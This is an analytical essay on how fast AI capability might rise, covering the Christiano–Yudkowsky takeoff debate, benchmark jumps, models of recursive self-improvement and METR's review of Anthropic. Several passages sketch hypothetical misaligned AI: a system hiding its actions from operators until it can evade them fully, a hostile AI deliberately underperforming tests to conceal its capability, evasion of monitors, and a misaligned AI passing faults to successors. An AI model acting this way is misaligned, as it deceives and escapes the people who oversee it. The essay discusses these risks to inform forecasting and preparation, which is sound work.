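The reasons for the jumps are more informative about AI than the average is. Some jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range, but their speed couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By 1919, when Alcock and Brown managed it, planes were already much faster than ships, so the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted this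 jump. Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles.

Other jumps occurred in measures that didn't capture what people wanted most. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high in the First World War, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was around one mile, but the gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload. The first transatlantic telegraph greatly sped up short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Nuclear weapons were a huge discontinuity in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly one in destruction per dollar.

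Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump can also depend on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. If AI progress accelerates, a forecaster who expects the old rate to continue may see a jump where someone using a better curve would not.

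On balance, this history supports Christiano. AI companies work hard to make their systems generally useful, and that goal is more central to their technology than a shell's height was to a gun. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at once. But two trends are a very small sample, and general intelligence might have a threshold of its own.

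### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thinks it does. In September 2021 he went through Christiano's essay line by line in a live chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the chat and the discussion that followed.

His main counterexample is humans. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were general enough to build nuclear power plants. Astral Codex Ten estimates that chimps and humans are separated by about seven million years of intermediate steps, a small part of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history, counting from 1955, would be about one year. The blog calls this comparison "very unlikely and forced", and it is hard to see why the two timescales should be proportional.

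Christiano replies that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing as chimps, not for doing science, so it could leave large gains in reasoning and technology untouched for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales suddenly jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies are trying to make their systems more useful, so they are unlikely to overlook anything so profitable.

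Yudkowsky answers that the human example is also evidence about how minds work. Evolution gave an ape so many new abilities with relatively few genetic changes that, he argues, there must be small changes to a mind that make it much more general. Those changes would exist even if developers were looking for something else, and someone could find one before less general AI had time to transform the economy.

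He is right that such changes are possible, but he has to show that developers will find one before they build weaker systems with large effects, and the human example can't show that. In 2021, he accepted that GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", and he did not rule out shallow systems having a huge impact first. The models of 2026 execute most of the research at leading AI companies, so they look much more like Christiano's intermediate systems than like chimps.

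### Missing insights

A jump could also come from a single key insight that makes everything else work, taking AI from far below human level to human level or beyond without passing through the stages between. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* contrasts this with gradual acceleration, in which early AI speeds up research a little and later AI speeds it up more.

Yudkowsky gives several examples of inventions that depended on getting the last piece right. Before the Wright brothers' first successful aeroplane, there was no version that flew 80 percent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added fairly little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

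Christiano doesn't think most technologies work this way, and he sees no particular reason why AI should depend more than usual on one secret ingredient. It seems to him that past AI systems depended relatively little on key insights. The study by AI Impacts offers some support, since it found that AlexNet, a 2012 program that many people remember as a breakthrough in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of the trend. That trend was very short, though, so this is not strong evidence.

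Nuclear weapons remain the most awkward example for Christiano's argument. Grace points out that they used a newly discovered source of energy, that governments suddenly spent enormous sums on them, and that by the time people understood they were possible, a huge effort to build them was already worthwhile. AI, by contrast, has had enormous investment for years, and researchers know of many ways to improve it gradually. A discovery comparable to fission is still possible, but nobody has identified a good candidate.

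### Thresholds

A nuclear reactor has a threshold at which its reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a tiny improvement in AI could have an enormous effect. If each fission leads to 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original strength after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its original strength. Something similar might happen when AI becomes good enough at improving itself.

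Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version will probably come first, but says it could come only a month or even an hour earlier, just as the first artificial nuclear reactor was slightly below the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction shortly before it started.

The reactor comparison leaves out how much longer a generation of AI takes. A generation of fission takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a reactor can go through 10,000 generations very quickly. If a new generation of AI takes three months to train, growth factors of 0.999 and 1.001 per generation lead to results less than 1 percent apart after a year, so crossing the threshold would be hard to notice at first. The danger would be much greater if an AI could improve itself within hours, without a long training run, or if its ability to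 improve itself rose far above the threshold in one step.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discuss a threshold of generality, beyond which a system could in principle learn to do anything. Christiano expects developers to cross it early, because generality is so useful that they'd accept a slow or expensive system to get it. The first fully general AI would then be weak in most other ways. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doesn't think it shows that progress afterwards would take years. A company excited by the result might immediately give the system a hundred times as much computing power.

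This objection is serious because Christiano's reply gives a reason the first general system might be weak, but not how long it would stay weak. Competition may weaken the objection a little, since companies already spend huge amounts on computing and would find it difficult to spend a hundred times as much on one project. That would be much easier, though, if the first version was small.

A threshold can also lie outside the AI. Yudkowsky imagines a system that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing. It waits because they would catch it, and acts once it can hide everything. A slight improvement in its ability to hide completely changes its behaviour. Like the flight across the Atlantic, this would be a sudden effect of a smooth rise, but it would be much harder to predict because the system would have good reason to hide how close it was to the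 threshold.

### Whether economic output is the right measure

Yudkowsky also objects to measuring takeoff by economic output. He expects annual growth to stay around 5 percent until AI kills everyone, so world output could fail Christiano's test even if AI capability had risen smoothly.

His reason is that regulation and slow adoption hold back the economy more than a lack of technology does. He says scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. AI might learn to drive or build houses years before governments let it do so freely. This argument doesn't apply to a hostile superintelligence, which wouldn't wait for government permission.

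This is a strong criticism of the test. The slow spread of delegated authority in ordinary firms partly supports it, and someone watching only economic statistics could miss most of what happens inside AI companies. But the criticism is a weaker argument against smooth progress in capability, because researchers can test models directly without waiting for the economy to respond.

Christiano later suggested looking at AI revenue as well. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that people who expect a fast takeoff think general AI could be earning anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when explosive growth begins, with each of the six tenfold ranges in between equally likely. Each time revenue rises tenfold without an explosion, a sixth of the original possibilities is ruled out. One critic replied that his own belief in a fast takeoff made no prediction about the revenue of today's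 models, because he thought truly general AI would be a different kind of system. That is a fair defence, but the more work models like today's take over, the harder it is to believe that they will have little effect before the different kind arrives.

Yudkowsky's examples show that a smooth history of invention can end in an abrupt effect. He says he is describing possibilities Christiano hasn't ruled out. To show that a jump is likely, he would also need to explain why AI will probably follow one of those paths. More of the historical evidence supports Christiano's view, but not enough to make the chance of a jump negligible.

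### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

AI progress in 2026 is a better test of whether capability jumps suddenly than comparisons with chimps or steamships. The most dramatic result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no prior knowledge solved every game, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best AI model scored 0.37 percent when the test came out in March. A later revision put the best score at 0.5 percent. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

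The apparent jump happened in several steps. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent in July.

The scoring makes progress look more abrupt than it is. A model's score on each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a good human player needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human therefore gets 1 percent, not 10. If models started at sixteen times as many actions and each new version halved the number, their scores would be 0.4, 1.6, 6.3, 25 and finally 100 percent. The actual record looks similar, though this is partly a coincidence, because real scores also depend on how many levels a model completes, and the testers planned to stop any model that used more than five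 times as many actions as the human. Still, the example shows how steady improvement in efficiency could produce a sharp rise in the score.

Test conditions also have a large effect on scores. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to start again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Its score rose from the official 7.8 percent to 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, although the model had not become any more capable. That rise is nearly fivefold, so OpenAI's "tripled" presumably refers to a different starting score.

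Astra scored 99.9 percent on a setup with similar features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score and Sol's 7.8 percent, which many people compared, come from different setups. On the more favourable setup, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a large gain in a few months.

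Some of the gain may also be specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by much less, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test, and ARC Prize attributed the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt later called Astra a "meaningful step change," according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

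We can't tell from ARC-AGI-3 whether there was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. The record hardly moved at first, so a straight line through the earliest scores would put GPT-5.6 Sol many years ahead of the trend. But a few months of scores near zero are a poor basis for prediction, and AI Impacts' researchers would probably not have called such a break robust.

### Why an index bends when a benchmark leaps

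A single benchmark can leap even when the underlying ability rises steadily. Epoch AI uses a formula that shows why. In its mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent.

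On a hypothetical benchmark where every question has a difficulty of 150 and the slope a is 0.5, a model with an ability of 140 scores 0.7 percent. If ability rises by 5 points every four months, the next scores are 7.6, 50 and 92 percent. The benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a year, although ability rises at a constant rate. The score changes much less before and after that year.

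The benchmarks in a composite index such as the ECI differ in difficulty. While scores on one benchmark rise quickly, others are still too hard or already too easy for scores to change much, so the index rises much more smoothly than a single benchmark score. Its growth can still speed up, or the index can even jump, if a new method improves performance on many benchmarks at once.

Something like this happened with reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months.

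Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data can't show exactly how abrupt the change was.

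WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike how companies have been training their models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The other measures focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers during training. Progress in tasks such as management or diplomacy may not have sped up as much.

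This fits a pattern that Grace noticed in older technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. But if it holds for AI, the faster trend that may follow a one-off gain is a greater concern than the size of the gain.

A smooth index can hide a jump in one dangerous ability, such as evading a monitor, if it averages that ability with dozens of harmless ones that are improving at the usual rate. So the ECI is good evidence about general progress, but a security team would still need to test for the particular abilities it is worried about.

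### The gain from Claude Mythos Preview

Another possible jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company's own version of the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. A forum writer who read the scores off Anthropic's chart by eye put Mythos Preview at about 161, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the earlier rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

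By AI Impacts' method, Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the earlier trend. A moderate discontinuity requires a lead of at least ten years, or about 155 points at the earlier rate, so the model's gain was far too small to count as one.

Four months may still matter a great deal in AI. AI Impacts chose thresholds, such as ten years of progress, that suit bridges and ships, but ten years of AI progress at recent rates would be an enormous change. A jump worth only two years could leave regulators and security teams far behind. Even if a discontinuity is unlikely, smaller jumps that would still be dangerous aren't ruled out.

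It is also hard to tell from one model whether the trend has changed. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the older trend. The forum writer thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, perhaps because it was larger than the Opus models. Anthropic credited the advance to human research and said AI had given little help, but it did not publish the details.

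### Progress the public cannot see

Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Decisions like this can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1.25 points a month. Customers would see gains of 2.5 points if the company released a new version every two months, but a single 15-point jump if it waited a year.

Forethought expects AI systems to be capable of causing a lot of change before superintelligence arrives, since technology rarely makes large jumps. It thinks people give too much attention to a "silent intelligence explosion", an extreme case in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough inside a laboratory leads quickly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects the most advanced systems to be research prototypes, far ahead of anything on sale.

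Earlier systems can't prepare the public if companies keep them private. This is a weakness in Christiano's argument, which relies partly on competition to bring intermediate versions into use. A company may have good reasons not to sell its best model, such as fear of a security disaster or a wish to keep the model for its own research. Its rivals' own models limit how far ahead it can get, and those rivals may still notice some of its progress, but legislators and hospital security teams would know much less.

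An AI could also hide progress from its developers. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a hostile system has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year. The developers would see a disappointing plateau and then a catastrophe, although the system had been improving smoothly throughout. The outside evaluators that Amodei has proposed could see a company's unreleased models, but they would find it much harder to assess a model that was deliberately failing their tests.

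## How gradual progress could still become very fast

AI progress could become many times faster, without any one model being far ahead of the last, if AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI. Astral Codex Ten compares that kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no breaks but is far too steep to ski down.

The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work, such as writing code and running experiments. The company sets thousands of copies to work on the next model. Some of their discoveries make that model more capable, so it can take over more of the research. Others reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. The company then uses this better or larger research workforce to build the model after that.

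Older technologies have similar loops. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could take over much more of the work. A company can also use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips often require years of manufacturing and construction. This is why most of the theory is about software.

### A simple model of the loop

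The simplest model is

**dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R**

A is the quality of the AI software, meaning how much useful work a company can get from a fixed number of chips, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. R is research effort, and b is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

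Each time software quality doubles, the research workforce doubles too, but doubling quality again takes 2^b times as much research. If b is 1, it takes twice as much, so the larger workforce finishes in the same time as before. If b is 0.5, it takes only 1.4 times as much, so they finish sooner. If b is 1.43, it takes 2.7 times as much, so they finish later.

Researchers usually talk about r, which is 1/b. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took 12.

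| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 |

When AI does all the research, software becomes 32 times as good in under three years if r = 2, but takes almost ten years if r = 0.7. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if r is above 1, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

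Neither path contains a jump, meaning a single step that brings as much progress as many years at the previous rate. At r = 2, software improves by about 5 percent in month 1 and by nearly a quarter in month 32, and the monthly gain grows slightly every month in between.

The model can't be right for long, though, because at r = 2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into the first 41 months. Real software would approach some limit before then, or research would run short of something other than researchers.

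### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the subfields the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

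Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fitted a growth model to historical data and found that software quality doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. He called his estimate of how fast spending had grown "shaky". His figure isn't quite comparable with Ho and Whitfill's, which counts only people, because spending also pays for equipment.

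Chan and colleagues estimate the speed of progress with a slightly richer model, in which doubling the number of researchers can more than double the pace of research or less than double it. With the average of Ho and Whitfill's figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

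Those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. This is odd because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers often duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. If the exponent on the number of researchers were half as large and ideas became harder to find half as quickly, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. So people who agree about r can still disagree about the speed by a factor of nearly two.

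The estimates of r could also be too high, because they come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. Or they could be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run. The central estimates are all above 1, which is some evidence that fully automated research would accelerate, but it would not be very surprising if it didn't.

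### What the model leaves out

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. A million new AI researchers sharing the existing supply might spend most of their time waiting. If useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. The shortage matters much less if researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large models, as they already can in some cases.

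Some ideas are useful only with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but fairly small ones when it is low. If the best future ideas are like this, automated researchers could discover excellent methods that nobody has enough chips to use.

Research tasks that are hard to automate could also limit the speed-up. When AI has taken over nine tenths of a research project, the remaining human work limits the speed-up to ten times, but only if every task is indispensable. Under Davidson's best guess, the project could become up to a thousand times as fast, because doing more of some tasks can partly make up for doing less of others. For example, an AI with poor judgement about which experiments to run could run more of them, though that takes chips. Davidson based this guess on economic evidence that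 he considered only weakly relevant, so the hundredfold difference between the two figures depends on an assumption that nobody has properly tested in AI research.

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies can get around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and a computer can check them. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

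Training also takes time, sometimes three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the "generation time". He shows that capability can't grow towards infinity as a particular date approaches unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if each generation takes three months and the gains rise from twofold to threefold to fourfold, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date. Companies could shorten the generation time by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to train with less computing power, but it is unclear how far they could shorten it.

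Nobody knows how far software can improve, either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) based its estimate of the limit on asking various people how much more efficient than the brain AI could become. A co-author later conceded in an online discussion that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in the paper's simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

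### Davidson's estimates of the speed

Davidson's 2023 model combines many of these considerations. It estimates the time between AI being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and being able to automate all of them. A task counts as automatable if companies could profitably automate it within a year if they made it a priority, even if they haven't done so.

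Davidson measures the distance in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of human and animal brains suggested a factor of only about 100.

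Companies can cover this distance by spending more on training, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. Under Davidson's best guesses, this takes about 12 years in the full model with human effort alone, and about five when AI also speeds up research and economic growth. He then ran simulations with many combinations of assumptions, and the median fell to about three years. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. His personal range, which allowed for things the model ignores, ran from about four months to 20 years, also with a median of three years.

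He thought AI would then go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation that shows why. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of one person's work. The calculation assumes that a doubling will be 100 times as hard by the time human-level AI arrives, and so will take 4 million years of work. The chips used to train that AI could then run about 100 million copies of it, enough to finish a doubling in about two weeks, which the calculation rounds up to a month. It is hard to believe that all 100 million could do useful work at once, but even if only one in twenty did, the doubling would take less than ten months.

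The blog tried different settings in an online version of the model and found it hard to remove the acceleration by changing one major setting at a time. Two changes did work, but they seemed to need values unlike anything in ordinary economies. The model's "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration, so it isn't inevitable. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034. In 2023, the blog already considered that far too late.

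The model assumes that capability rises smoothly with research effort, so it can't be used to judge whether AI will make a sudden jump. But it does show that someone who rejects jumps completely can still expect most of the change to happen within a few years.

Davidson later co-wrote *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) at the research organisation Forethought. The paper argues that even if a software loop never starts or soon levels off, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving chip technology and eventually by helping to produce more chips. These loops might start more gradually but could also become very fast. They would probably spread power more widely than a software explosion, which could happen inside one company, because a loop that includes chip production would need many industries and countries.

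### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

The simple model applies once AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more people and bought no more chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and their question applies however much of the research AI does.

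They describe AI development as a chain of links and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Better algorithms can also directly make the next discovery easier or harder. To find the total strength of this feedback, they multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. If the total is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

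As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up further discoveries by 0.3 percent. It also makes models 0.9 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discoveries by 0.9 percent. The total is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 1.11, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments halves the effect of capability on discoveries to 0.45 percent, the total falls to about 0.7, which is below 1, and progress slows down even though the models are as capable as before.

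Cunningham and colleagues combine several rough estimates to see where AI stands today. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled, so doubling research effort seems to roughly double efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort in turn, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

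The actual gain per point seems to be lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still uncertain. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At the threshold, 16 points would have raised research effort roughly tenfold.

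So the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the calculation is very uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own estimates and staff time is only one part of research effort. A lower gain would strengthen the conclusion. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the loop may already be strong enough.

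The 9 percent gain per point is also an average over more than a year. If the gain was 4 percent for each of the first eight points and 14 percent for each of the last eight, the total would still be about fourfold, and the loop would now be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have been rising. The companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders have almost no data on what the companies spend on the agents.

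### Narrow acceleration before broad acceleration

AI is likely to help with some parts of its own development much more than others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that may run out. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that process free would save only another $5 million. Progress looks rapid at first, then almost stops until AI can improve the other process too.

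Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If software uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

They expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly and cheaply. These include mathematics, games, much of programming and many of the tasks involved in making AI more efficient. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only these abilities to keep going. AI could therefore become extremely good at speeding up its own training while improving much more slowly at managing a hospital, negotiating a contract or judging which scientific questions are important.

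AI progress seems more likely to speed up mainly on tasks where success is easy to check than to speed up equally on everything, but it may not stay that narrow. An AI that is very good at research on algorithms might discover how to learn from a few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. It could then quickly pick up messier skills, where success is harder to check. Even narrow acceleration is dangerous enough to worry about, because success at breaking into computers is often easy to check too.

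### The argument for preparing early

The most prominent case for taking all this seriously is a September 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, that this could trigger an intelligence explosion, and that governments should prepare before they know whether it will. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson.

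The argument starts with the size of the possible AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks with an eight-hour limit, models used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if we allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which could easily be wrong. But even if it cost 100 times as much, the middle estimate would be 200,000.

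They then discuss the obstacles, including diminishing returns and shortages of chips and data, and conclude that the evidence is mixed but consistent with an explosion. They cite an earlier version of the work by Cunningham and colleagues for the claim that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting close, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

One of their main fears is that an intelligence explosion would upset the balance of power. Courts, legislatures and rival countries can restrain a powerful organisation only while it can't vastly outthink them. A state with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. They also worry that a misaligned AI doing research could "poison" its successors by passing its faults on to them.

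Because progress during an explosion would outrun normal policymaking, they want governments to do three things beforehand:

1. Find out how far companies have automated their research, for example by requiring standard reports.
2. Develop ways to limit the pace, such as a cap on how much capabilities can increase in a given period.
3. Prepare to adapt, with emergency plans and stronger checks on how governments themselves use AI.

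The argument holds even if an explosion is unlikely, as long as it is likely enough to justify preparing. The argument is therefore strongest for the reporting requirements, which would impose a fairly small burden and produce data that everyone in this debate lacks. A cap on capabilities would be much more burdensome and would delay real benefits. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except the one it favours.

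### Factories, laboratories and governments

Even if AI research became ten times as fast, the rest of the world might not, because much technological development happens outside computers. Scientists have to wait for cells to grow, and companies have to find materials, train staff and get permission to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the more dramatic view that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months.

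Suppose a new kind of battery takes two years to invent and three years to put into production. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the whole process takes 3.2 years instead of five. AI could also produce ten times as many battery designs, but the same builders and inspectors would have to handle them all, so most would have to wait.

Astral Codex Ten describes a traveller who takes the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, the Romans would need centuries to build up the steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries before they could start on the aircraft. People who expect faster change reply that a superintelligent AI would design robots to build the factories, or find a shortcut nobody has thought of. Sceptics ask who would build the first robots. This argument is hard to settle because it depends on what an AI much cleverer than people could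 invent.

Davidson made a "wild guess" at the size of the difference. With unlimited human-level AI but no extra machines or equipment, research on computer hardware might go about 100 times as fast, while the world economy might become only about six times as large. Even sixfold growth would take about 65 years in an economy that doubles every 25 years. The sixfold limit would also rise as AI helped people build more machines.

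Politics could slow progress further. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays would slow the loop itself if AI progress still depended on more computing power. Other delays, such as ordinary firms taking years to adopt new tools, would slow AI's effects on the economy but not necessarily the research.

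## What measurements and forecasts said about the speed in late 2026

AI companies keep most of their data on how much AI speeds up AI research private. Anthropic let METR, the organisation that introduced time horizons, study some of this data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The information Anthropic shared included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also held about 15 interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports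 that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on the index's benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

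The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi thinks the internal models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

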